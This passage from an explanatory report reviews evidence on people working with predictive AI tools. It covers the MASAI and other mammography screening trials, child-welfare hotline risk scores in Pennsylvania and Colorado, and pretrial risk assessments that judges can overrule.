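These experiments show how a radiologist can misuse AI, but not whether a screening programme finds more cancers with it. The MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial tested that directly. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to AI-supported reading or to standard double reading. They excluded 19 from the analysis. The women didn't know which group they were in, but the radiologists did.

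In the AI group, a system named Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or more. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but they had to turn on the marks and were told to do so only after reading the images themselves. For the riskiest 1% of mammograms, radiologists still made the decision, but they were told to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

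*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds two years of follow-up to the earlier figures from Hernström and colleagues. The interval cancer counts in the table come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | AI with one or two radiologists | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
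| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with a 95% confidence interval from 9% to 51%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. They did so without recalling noticeably more healthy women, a problem that computer-aided detection had failed to avoid. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, most of which were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they hadn't yet grown into the surrounding tissue.

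The rate of interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse, with "much worse" defined as a rate more than 20% higher. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall in interval cancers to an 18% rise. The upper end is below 1.20, so the trial met its standard, known as non-inferiority. But the range also includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the trial doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Lund University's announcement mentions "fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the count, 82 against 93.

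The rise in sensitivity has firmer statistical support, but it also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it was 338 out of 420 with AI and 262 out of 355 without. Researchers had randomly assigned the women to two groups of almost the same size, so about the same number in each should have had cancer. Some of the gap between 420 and 355 may be chance, but most of it is probably cancers in the control group that nobody had found yet.

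Finding those cancers early is a benefit if they would have become dangerous, but some may never have caused harm, in which case the AI group's higher sensitivity partly reflects unnecessary treatment. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade in situ cancers, the kind most likely to be harmless, which favours the first possibility. Later screening rounds would give better evidence, because cancers that radiologists missed in the control group should start to show up by then.

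MASAI also can't show which part of the arrangement helped. Radiologists in the AI group had a risk score, marks on the image and an instruction to recall the riskiest cases, and they knew they were working with AI. Sixteen radiologists, most of them experienced, took part, using one AI system and one make of mammography machine. Less experienced readers might follow the software's mistakes more often, as they did in Dratsch's experiment.

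Studies in Germany and Denmark had similar results, but they are weaker evidence about cause because neither assigned women at random. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* summarizes PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women in which radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, at a similar recall rate. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after the national programme introduced AI, and false positives fell. Differences between the women or the radiologists could account for part of the gain in both studies.

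### Where the 44 percent came from

The radiologists in MASAI's AI group did 44% fewer readings than those in the double-reading group. In a programme that screens 100 women, double reading takes 200 readings. If one radiologist reads 90 of the mammograms and two read the other ten, the total is 90 + 20 = 110, which is 45% fewer. The trial's figure is slightly different because both groups averaged slightly more readings per woman than in this example.

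In MASAI, the whole saving in readings came from removing the second radiologist from about nine mammograms in ten, and one radiologist still read every mammogram. MASAI didn't test letting the software clear mammograms with scores from 1 to 7 by itself, which would have cut the total to about 40 readings per 100 women.

An American clinic already has one reader per mammogram, so adopting the Swedish method would increase the readings for 100 women from 100 to 110. The clinic might find more cancers, but it could reduce the work only by letting some mammograms go unread by a radiologist, as Katz proposed. Readings are also an imperfect measure of work, because a high-risk mammogram with several marks to check probably takes longer to read than a normal one.

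The trial gives one small example of why a programme needs people as a fallback. Software failures left 342 mammograms in the AI group, fewer than one in 150, without a score, so radiologists read them in the standard way. A programme with no spare readers would have had to delay those results.

### What the first reader adds

No group in MASAI went without a radiologist, so the trial can't show how much the remaining radiologist contributed. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* explains in its comparison of prospective trials that two other studies help show this, but it advises against averaging their results with MASAI's because the researchers asked different questions.

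AI-STREAM, a study in South Korea, took place in a screening programme where one radiologist reads each mammogram. Radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without it, and the recall rate didn't change significantly. AI didn't replace a reader, so AI-STREAM is a clearer case of augmentation than MASAI.

ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, addresses more directly whether a human reader is needed. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI assessed it separately. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, a panel of radiologists decided whether to recall the woman. The researchers could then work out which cancers each combination would have found. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports totals of 261 cancers for one radiologist with AI and 250 for two radiologists. The AI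 alone found 98% as many cancers as the two radiologists (confidence interval 93% to 104%), which also met the study's standard for being no worse.

From these figures, the AI alone would have found about 245 cancers, and adding one radiologist would have raised the total by about 16. The study covered roughly 58,000 women, so that is one extra cancer for about every 3,600 additional readings. The radiologist makes a real contribution, but a programme would have to weigh it against her time and needless recalls, as with Lubarsky's negative mammograms.

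Even under "AI alone," the panel decided on every mammogram that the AI flagged, so only those it cleared would have gone unread by a person. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of a similar plan, in which Moshina and colleagues applied AI to 30,724 past examinations that used a three-dimensional form of mammography. If radiologists had read only the examinations the AI rated as high risk, the number of readings would have fallen by about 70%, and 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found would have been missed. Removing second readers can cut readings by half at most, so with a 70% cut, many women's images would have had no human reader.

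Both studies suggest that the first radiologist finds a modest number of cancers that good software misses. Their shared weakness is that radiologists still read the mammograms, so neither study followed women through a system in which a clear result from the AI was final. A programme without first readers would still have to keep checking the software, but a radiologist could do some of that by reading a random sample of the cleared mammograms.

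### AI as the second reader in Britain

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) also uses two readers and is short of radiologists. In an article for Imperial College London, O'Hare reports on research into using Google's AI as one of the two. In the largest part, researchers ran the software on mammograms from 2015 and 2016, with 115,973 in the final analysis. The AI detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader. It also detected a quarter of the interval cancers. Using the AI as the second reader would have reduced human readings by 32%.

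The software did less well on current cases. When the researchers tried it at 12 sites in London and adjusted its threshold, it still flagged more women for recall than the human readers did. Disagreements have to go to a third reader, who may wrongly dismiss a cancer that only the AI detected. The researchers therefore also studied this step, called arbitration, in 50,000 women. The AI caused more arbitration but still reduced the total workload.

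A much larger trial, EDITH, compares two ways of using AI with the present system. According to the University of Warwick's *Information for the public*, it will include 660,000 women at about 30 screening centres, who are randomly assigned to three groups. In the first, two experts read the mammogram. In the second, one expert reads it, and the AI then looks for cancers the expert may have missed. In the third, the AI first rates the likelihood of cancer, then one expert reads the mammogram if the likelihood is low, or two if it is high. At least one expert looks at every image in all three groups. Women can opt out of AI and have two experts read their mammograms.

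In the trial's second group, AI replaces the second reader, according to the trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025). If the expert and the AI disagree, a third expert or a panel arbitrates, so the AI can't recall a woman by itself. In the third group, a very high score always leads to arbitration, even if the experts see nothing wrong.

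The order matters because of Alberdi's and Dratsch's findings. An expert who reads first can't be falsely reassured because the AI flagged nothing, though she may still be less careful because she knows the AI will check her work. An expert who already knows that the AI considers a mammogram low-risk has a reason to look less closely. The researchers plan to record how readers behave, including how long they have been working and how experienced they are, so the trial may show when readers become less careful.

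Either use of AI will count as a meaningful improvement if it finds at least one more cancer per 1,000 women than double reading and leads to no more than two extra recalls per 1,000. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* says recruitment has begun at Cambridge University Hospitals and that the aim is to find out whether one specialist is enough for most images. The main results are due at the end of the four-year trial. Figures for interval cancers need at least three more years of follow-up after a woman's mammogram, so a full British counterpart to the Swedish result is unlikely before the end of 2031.

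## Child-abuse hotline workers and a faulty risk score

A radiologist and an AI tool usually examine the same mammogram, so the radiologist has little information that the tool lacks. A child-protection worker also hears an allegation, which the scoring software may not use. One reason to leave a decision to a person is that she may know something the tool doesn't, and child protection is a better test of that reason than radiology. In Pennsylvania, a software fault let researchers see what these workers do when a tool shows them wrong scores for real families.

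### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

When someone calls the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate the family. Pennsylvania requires an investigation if the caller alleges abuse, so the worker's discretion mostly covers suspected neglect and other problems short of abuse. She listens to the caller, looks the family up in the county's records and writes a report for her supervisor, which takes 25 to 35 minutes on average, according to Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*.

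The caller's account may be vague, and the records contain hundreds of items. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to condense those records into one number. The tool uses demographic data and records of child-welfare cases, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health for everyone connected with the call. One model estimates how likely each child is to be removed from home, and another estimates how likely someone is to call about the child again. The tool converts each estimate to a score from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest one.

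The score is a forecast, and a worker can accept it but still think the call doesn't justify an investigation. In the years the researchers studied, workers were free to depart from most scores. But if any child scored 18 or more for risk of removal from the home, the tool displayed a "mandatory" flag, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the call without an investigation. A high score for risk of another call didn't trigger the flag by itself.

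### Two scores for the same family

The software looked up each family's records while the worker was handling the call. The fault made some of these searches return zero instead of a larger number, so the tool could treat a family with several earlier reports as if it had none. Cheng and Chouldechova write that the fault lasted until February 2019, two and a half years after the launch, and that the workers didn't know about it. The workers could still open the records themselves and see the correct information.

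The county was open about the fault, so De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, could compare the score each worker saw with a corrected score calculated later. Researchers could not ethically have deliberately shown workers false scores about real children. If the workers had simply followed the tool, families with the same displayed score would have had the same chance of an investigation, whatever their corrected scores.

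Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose corrected score was higher, but only around 30% of the others. The workers seem to have had good reason. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose displayed score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

The workers also took the tool into account. Before the launch, they investigated 58% of the calls that would have had a mandatory flag under the corrected scores, and afterwards they investigated 71%. The overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%, so the county was investigating different families rather than more.

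De-Arteaga and colleagues also found that workers investigated 66% of all flagged calls, but only 57% of those the tool flagged by mistake. They conclude that people with the authority to depart from a tool's advice can protect families from its errors, and that full automation would be risky.

### How much the fault can show

Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova later reworked the analysis in a new version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They counted calls rather than children and accounted for the month, the type of allegation and the worker who took the call. The main finding held up, but the new version makes it clearer how much one can conclude from the fault.

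Most errors were small. In the 10,946 calls after the launch, the displayed score was too low 53% of the time, too high 24% of the time and correct 22% of the time, but only 10% of cases were off by more than five points. Investigating a family scored 12 instead of 13 hardly shows that a worker caught an error. Missing flags were a bigger problem. By the corrected scores, 2,849 calls should have had a flag, but 1,958 of them (69%) did not. Workers investigated the calls with missing flags about as often as the correctly flagged ones.

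Fogliato and colleagues could also partly predict the size of the error from other facts about the case, so the errors weren't random. When the displayed score was too low, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times those for a correctly scored call with the same corrected score. Once an investigation had begun, the odds that the county would offer services or reopen an old case were about 2.8 times as high. These families were apparently in more trouble than their corrected scores suggested, perhaps because families with long records had more information that the fault could erase.

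The workers may therefore have been responding to signs of danger rather than noticing that a score was wrong. This makes little difference to the children, but it affects what we can expect of people who supervise software. The workers made up for many individual errors without discovering the fault that caused them. The county might have found the fault sooner if somebody had asked why workers kept investigating families with low scores.

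The evidence is weaker for scores that were too high, because only 41 calls were wrongly flagged. If the 57% figure in the first version came from a similar number of calls, its margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way, so the nine-point gap could easily be chance. In the new version, workers investigated wrongly flagged calls more often than calls that rightly had no flag, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. Fogliato and colleagues take this as a hint of automation bias. Such bias would be unsurprising, since workers needed a supervisor's permission to close a flagged call.

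Both versions mostly assess workers by whether they agreed with the corrected score. But that score is only a better forecast, and some families with high scores don't need an investigation. Whether a family received services is a more useful check, but the same agency decides who gets them, and this check doesn't cover families the agency never visited. Nobody knows which calls the county should have investigated, so we can't get *r* and *w* in the earlier formula from these figures.

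### What workers knew about the family

In Allegheny County, the workers used some information that the tool should have had. Repairing the software would restore the missing records, but the tool still wouldn't have what the caller had just said. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) examined that kind of knowledge in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* They analysed transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of possible maltreatment. The county had randomly chosen some teams to see a risk score.

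Douglas County's tool used 460 items from child-welfare and benefits records to predict whether a child would be removed from home within two years. It didn't use the new hotline report. Caseworkers read that report, considered who had made it and discussed what was happening in the family now. They trusted statements from police officers and health workers but were wary of claims by divorcing adults. They usually gave little weight to a parent's drinking unless it endangered the child, for example if the parent drove drunk with the child in the car.

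They also knew about help the family was already getting. In four cases, they justified closing a report partly because a social worker was already involved or somebody had referred the parents to a substance-abuse counsellor. In another case, they thought the score was too high because it reflected old allegations against a parent the child didn't stay with overnight, while the new report named a step-parent as the adult living with the child. In another, a child had been hurt in a fight with their mother. The team would have investigated whatever the score was, and one caseworker guessed that the score would have been 1 without the family's earlier history.

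Facts like these are good reasons to depart from a score. But the transcripts also show caseworkers defending decisions they had already made. They questioned only the scores that conflicted with their decisions. Some of their explanations were wrong. One caseworker said a score was low because the family's only record was a drink-driving charge, but the tool didn't use parents' criminal records. Eiermann and colleagues found that many caseworkers had little idea how the score worked, despite three hours of compulsory training.

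The score rarely changed a decision. Caseworkers called mid-range scores "useless", and Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the outcome. In one, a score of 16 led a team to reconsider unexplained cuts on a child. In the other, a score of 20 led a team to pass new allegations of sexual abuse to colleagues already handling a report about the child. Across all the reports, the score was not significantly linked to the decision to investigate.

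Eiermann and colleagues cite earlier interviews about racial disparities in screening, in which caseworkers also regarded such tools as experimental and possibly flawed. Transcripts are better evidence than interviews because people may misremember how they decided. But the recorded caseworkers knew researchers were recording them, and all worked in one county. The transcripts also don't show what later happened to the children, so it can be hard to tell a well-informed decision from a stubborn one.

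### A trial that followed the children

To test whether a score helped children, Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomized trial with 4,681 children in another Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. When a household first appeared, they randomly assigned it to a group whose scores caseworkers could see or to one whose scores were hidden. Children who were reported again stayed in the same group. Teams of about five caseworkers discussed each report and had to decide unanimously what to do.

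The tool again predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years. It relied mainly on the family's history with child protection and didn't use the new allegation. Caseworkers didn't have to consult it, but their notes show they did in at least 73% of cases.

Grimon and Mills then checked hospital records from across the state, which don't depend on the child-protection agency's judgment. Injury-related hospital admissions were about 17 per 100 children without the score and about 13 with it, a fall of 21%. The *p*-value was 0.068, so a difference at least this large would appear about 7% of the time if the tool had no effect. That is suggestive but falls short of the usual 5% standard.

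Grimon and Mills also combined injuries with five other measures, such as emergency admissions and visits related to drugs, into an index of harm. The index fell by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046). All six measures improved, which is encouraging, but none of the individual improvements was statistically significant at the 5% level. They had chosen the six measures before the trial, but not this way of combining them. The tool's lead developer also co-leads the research programme that includes the trial, so a trial by an unconnected team would be valuable.

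The caseworkers seem to have gotten these results by becoming better at choosing among children with similar scores. They investigated about 30% of children in both groups, and they weren't following the score, since children with high scores were hardly more likely to be investigated than children with low ones. When caseworkers could see the score, the children they decided not to investigate later came to less harm, and the share of investigated children with injuries rose from 6% to about 11%.

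The teams' notes suggest how this happened. When the score was available, caseworkers more often mentioned siblings and custody and used words such as "new" and "prior" that relate current events to the past. The benefit was concentrated in complicated cases, such as those in which caseworkers expressed uncertainty in their notes. A summary of the family's history may have left the team more time to think about the new allegation. Grimon and Mills acknowledge that any reminder of that history might have worked as well as the score.

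When teams saw the score may help explain why it seemed to matter more in the trial than in Douglas County. Douglas County told its teams to discuss the report and reach an assessment before looking at the score, so they had a decision to defend. In the trial, a team member read out the allegation, somebody looked up the score, and then the team deliberated. This order seems to have helped the teams ask better questions, though it could also make people rely too much on the score, as readers of mammograms sometimes do with software. Nobody has tested the two orders against each other in child protection, and the counties differed in other ways.

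### The caseworker compared with the score alone

The trial is good evidence of augmentation but much weaker evidence of synergy, because Grimon and Mills had no group in which the score alone decided. The law wouldn't have allowed such a group, so they simulated one.

The researchers took the children whose scores had stayed hidden and supposed that the county had investigated the 30% with the highest scores. For children whose treatment this would not have changed, they used the real hospital records. If caseworkers had investigated a child outside the top 30%, the researchers assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation, which favours the score. If caseworkers had not investigated a child in the top 30%, the researchers tried a range of guesses about how much an investigation would have helped.

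Under realistic assumptions, caseworkers with the score did better than the score alone, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. Grimon and Mills still conclude that caseworkers with the score would do better than automation, which the figures for harm don't establish. Their simulation makes assumptions that favor the score, so caseworkers may contribute more than it suggests. The clearest evidence that they contribute something is that children's outcomes improved even though caseworkers didn't choose children by score.

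Grimon and Mills also considered a rule like Allegheny County's flag, which would push caseworkers to investigate the highest-scoring children. Children with a score of 20 whom caseworkers chose not to investigate later had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the score was hidden, but only 0.1 above when caseworkers could see it. Requiring investigations of these children might have prevented a lot of harm before the tool was introduced, but it would probably add little once caseworkers were using the score well.

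This advantage depends on what the software leaves out. The county limited the tool to the family's history, partly to remind caseworkers that their own expertise mattered. A future tool could also use the allegation, just as imaging software could use a patient's clinical history. To keep the advantage, caseworkers would then need other information that the tool lacked, such as whether a particular caller is reliable.

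### Different workers, different decisions

Workers who can correct a faulty score can also make a good one worse. Two workers may also treat similar families differently, a concern that also arises when judges overrule risk scores. Cheng and Chouldechova looked for such differences in Allegheny County. They compared senior workers, who had handled at least 300 calls both before and after the tool was introduced, with junior workers, who had started afterwards and also handled at least 300.

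Senior workers were far more likely to order an investigation, even when the displayed score and other facts about the case were the same. Junior workers followed the score more closely. So a family's chance of being investigated depended partly on which worker took the call.

The difference doesn't show which group was right. Senior workers may have recognized dangers that their colleagues missed, or they may have sent investigators to many families who didn't need them. Following the score would make decisions more consistent, but while the fault lasted, it would also have repeated the software's mistakes. Cheng and Chouldechova found no evidence that experience affected how well workers made up for those mistakes. This is mildly reassuring about junior workers, although a real difference might have been too small to detect.

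De-Arteaga and colleagues had worried about workers who had never screened calls without a score. Those who learned the job before 2016 had practice reading the raw records, which may have helped them when the scores were wrong. Because child-welfare agencies lose staff quickly, Cheng and Chouldechova urge them to preserve that knowledge. If new workers learn mainly to interpret the score, they may still make the final decision but be much less able to recognize when the score is wrong.

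Discretion can also allow racial bias. In the Colorado trial, when the score was hidden, caseworkers were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average risk scores than other children with similar scores. When caseworkers could see the score, the gap almost disappeared. The trial included only 170 Black children, so the size of the gap is very uncertain, but the result is a reason not to assume that people are fairer than software.

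In Allegheny County, however, workers' decisions produced a smaller racial gap than the score alone would have. After the county introduced the tool, workers investigated 62% of calls involving Black children and 53% of other calls, a gap of nine percentage points, the same as before. Fogliato and colleagues calculated that if workers had investigated the same number of calls but chosen them only by the displayed score, the rates would have been 66% and 51%, a gap of 15 points. Workers also treated poorer and richer neighbourhoods more alike than they would have by following the score alone.

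A smaller gap doesn't prove better judgment, because choosing families by lottery would remove the gap while leaving many children in danger. But the share of investigations that led to services or a reopened case rose from 25% to 33% after the tool arrived, so the workers seem to have become more selective without widening the gap.

Counties can make decisions more consistent without handing them to the software, such as by having several people discuss each report, as the Colorado counties do, or by reviewing cases in which experienced and new workers disagree. In the county where Grimon and Mills ran their trial, state law also prevents workers from following the score in every case. It requires an investigation when there is a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child has no history and a low score. It also rules out an investigation if the new allegation doesn't meet the legal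 definition of abuse or neglect, even if the child has a long history and a high score.

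## Judges who overrule pretrial risk scores

In Allegheny County, researchers couldn't count how often call workers were right to depart from the score. Bail decisions are similarly hard to evaluate, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. But courts often assign cases to judges roughly at random, and economists have used this to estimate whether judges who overrule a risk score do better than the score.

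### Release or jail

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will await trial at home or in jail. She can release him on his promise to return, add conditions such as regular check-ins, or set monetary bail, which he loses if he breaks the rules. If she sets bail higher than he can pay, he stays in jail.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city whose law directs judges to release most defendants while keeping pretrial misconduct low, where misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends. Judges there may consider only facts that bear on that risk, so they can't jail someone as a punishment or for refusing to admit guilt. New York City's judges base the release decision on whether a defendant would fail to appear in court, according to Rambachan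 and Ludwig's *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (2024).

The mid-Atlantic city's tool adds up points for factors such as age, earlier arrests, pending charges and being on probation. It gives each defendant one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention for anyone with a 6 for a new arrest, about 16% of defendants, and release for everyone else, usually with check-ins.

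Judges also receive facts that the tool does not use, such as details of the charge, whether the defendant has a home and a telephone, and any warning from a pretrial officer about mental illness or a threat to a witness. They usually decide from the paperwork before the hearing, which takes place by video and generally lasts less than five minutes. They can override the tool for any reason. They released 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

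### The missing outcomes

These overrides are hard to evaluate. Suppose Judge A handles 100 cases and releases 80 defendants. If the judge had instead released the 80 with the lowest risk scores, most of them would have been the same people.

| Judge A's 100 defendants | Number | Known misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and tool would both release | 70 | 9 |
| Judge releases, tool would detain | 10 | 3 |
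| Judge detains, tool would release | 10 | unknown |
| Judge and tool would both detain | 10 | unknown |

Twelve of the 80 people Judge A released missed court or were rearrested, a misconduct rate of 15%. The tool's rate depends on how the ten people she jailed against its advice would have behaved if released. It would have been 9 in 80, or about 11%, if none of them had missed court or been rearrested, and 19 in 80, or about 24%, if all of them had. So Judge A might be better or worse than the tool.

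Random assignment helps to estimate what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Suppose Judge B, in the same court, releases all of the 80 lowest-scoring defendants among her own 100, and ten of them (12.5%) commit misconduct. Cases are assigned to judges at random, so about ten of Judge A's 80 lowest-scoring defendants would also have committed misconduct if released. The table already shows nine among those she did release. That leaves about one among the ten she jailed against the tool's advice, compared with three among the ten she released in their place. Judge A's overrides therefore raised the misconduct rate from 12.5% to 15%. With so few cases the difference could easily be luck, so real studies need thousands.

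A real court may have no judge who releases everyone with a low score. Angelova and colleagues therefore plotted many judges' misconduct rates against their release rates, fitted a line, and extended it to the point where a judge would release everyone. The estimated misconduct rate at that point depends somewhat on the shape of the line. For all defendants together, it was 14.7% with a straight line and 13.5% with a more flexible curve. But without random assignment of cases to judges, the researchers could have said only that between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the tool.

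They also compared each judge with the tool when both released the same share of defendants. A judge who accepts the tool's ranking of defendants but wants to release more of them will override it often, but that doesn't lower her result under this method. She does worse than the tool only if she releases riskier people in place of safer ones. The result is an average for each judge, so it can't be used to tell which of her overrides were corrective.

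### A simulation in New York

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used New York bail cases to estimate how much better an algorithm could do than judges. They too used the near-random assignment of cases to judges to deal with the missing outcomes. In one simulation, an algorithm that jailed as many people as the judges had, but chose them by predicted risk, reduced crime by up to 24.7%. It could instead jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime.

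Those are large gains, but they come from replacing the judges' decisions. The simulation doesn't show what would happen if judges could see the forecasts and overrule them. The judges might correct some of the algorithm's mistakes, or ignore it and lose most of the benefit.

Courthouse News reports that Ashesh Rambachan later estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes when they predict misconduct from defendants' characteristics. That figure is a minimum, so it is compatible with Kleinberg's large gains, but it doesn't show that most judges predict badly.

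### Kentucky's judges and their old habits

Kentucky made risk assessments mandatory but left the decision to judges. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) reports that the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months, with the largest increase among those the tool rated low or moderate risk. By early 2016, more than half of the increase had disappeared, according to The Intercept (2020). Stevenson told the magazine that judges were "going back to their prior ways".

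The judges may have drifted because they learned from defendants who didn't return to court or because they went back to old habits, so the drift doesn't prove they were wrong. A comparison over time also can't rule out that other changes in the state caused it. But Kentucky's experience is a good reason not to treat a simulated gain as a forecast of what a court will get, since judges who are free to ignore a tool may use it less each year.

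A tool's recommendation can change judges' decisions even when its risk prediction stays the same, as McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared Kentucky cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they did not. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright suggests that a recommendation protects judges because they can share the blame with the tool if a released defendant commits a crime.

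Elections may also make judges less willing to overrule recommendations to detain. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow these recommendations for high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterward. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so following the recommendations more often didn't make the judges' decisions noticeably more accurate.

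### Sixty-two judges

The mid-Atlantic study measures the effect of overrides more directly. It covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Angelova and colleagues released it as a working paper in 2023 and published it in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

The judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points compared with letting the tool choose the same number of people to release. About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, and the other 10% did better. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random.

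The claim about random choice is the least certain, with a margin of error of about 28 percentage points either way. It also relies on a small difference. Of the people judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if the city had released everyone. The margin of error on that estimate is about two points, which is larger than the difference. The finding that most judges did worse than the tool is much firmer, because its margin is about 12 points. But that margin also means the share of judges who beat the tool could be close to zero or above 20%.

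The differences between judges persist over time, so they aren't just luck. Angelova and colleagues divided each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. A judge whose earlier cases suggested a misconduct rate one point above the tool's was, on average, about 0.7 points above it in the later half.

Some judges can add value even if judges do worse than the tool on average. Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a stronger and a weaker group. Misconduct was 1.5 points lower than under the tool in the stronger group and 3.5 points higher in the weaker one. For the overall loss to be 2.4 points, the stronger group must have handled roughly 22% of the cases (0.78 × 3.5 − 0.22 × 1.5 = 2.4). This group is bigger than the 10% who beat the tool because it included any judge who, given the data, had more than a one-in-ten chance of being better than the tool.

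### What the better judges did differently

The two groups overrode the tool about equally often and at similar risk scores. They also treated the facts the tool uses, such as earlier arrests, in much the same way. The main difference seems to be how they used information the tool doesn't consider.

Weaker judges were more reluctant to release people with no telephone or an out-of-state address, though neither fact did much to predict misconduct. They were more willing to release people when the pretrial officer had recorded a warning, even though those warnings did predict misconduct. In a survey answered by 28 judges, the stronger ones put less weight on demographic facts such as race and more on mental health, substance abuse and money. One argument for leaving the final decision to a person is that people may know facts of this kind that the algorithm lacks, but most of the judges here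 who had extra information used it badly.

Weaker judges also overreacted to recent cases. Angelova and colleagues studied judges who had just heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Usually a different judge had released him, so the case provided little information about the next defendant. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the stronger judges' barely changed. Across all judges, the rate fell by ten points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants. The additional people in jail were mostly low-risk, and misconduct didn't measurably fall.

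The stronger judges set monetary bail less often and relied more on supervision and drug or alcohol treatment. This complicates the paper's explanation that they were better at predicting misconduct. If treatment prevents misconduct, a judge could outperform the tool by helping the defendants she releases, even if she is no better at choosing whom to release. That help would still be a good reason to keep her making the decision, but a different reason from better prediction.

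A court would have difficulty recognizing good judges from their backgrounds. Experience, party, gender, race, a law degree and time as a prosecutor did not predict who was in the stronger group. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in it, but that could be chance, because the researchers tested many traits.

### A trial in Wisconsin

For *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2023), Kosuke Imai and colleagues randomly chose the cases in which a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, would see a risk assessment. In their preliminary data, showing the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterward. Kentucky's experience also suggests that providing a score may not change much.

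A later analysis of the trial, *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2024), found that the tool's recommendations didn't significantly improve the accuracy of decisions about cash bail, and that following them automatically would generally have produced worse decisions than the judge made. This doesn't necessarily contradict the mid-Atlantic study, because the two made different comparisons. The Wisconsin analysis tested the tool's recommendations as they stood, so a tool that recommended cash bail too often would do badly even if it ranked defendants well. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the tool's cutoff to match each judge's release rate. A court that automated its decisions would have to choose a cutoff, and a bad one could cancel the benefit of ranking defendants well.

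### Aims that the score leaves out

Defenders of judicial discretion can argue that overruling a score isn't necessarily a mistake. The score predicts misconduct, but a judge may also care about how serious the misconduct would be, whether she treats similar defendants alike, and what jail would do to a particular person. For example, she might release a single mother instead of a slightly safer defendant with no children. She might also worry about her own standing, because a score that misrepresents risk can discredit the officials who rely on it. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) examines how concerns about legitimacy affect judges' use of scores.

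Researchers can test some of these aims. The weaker judges don't do well even when researchers count only violent crime, which suggests that they aren't concentrating on preventing violence and tolerating missed court dates. When Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the tool. Kleinberg and colleagues also found that their algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime.

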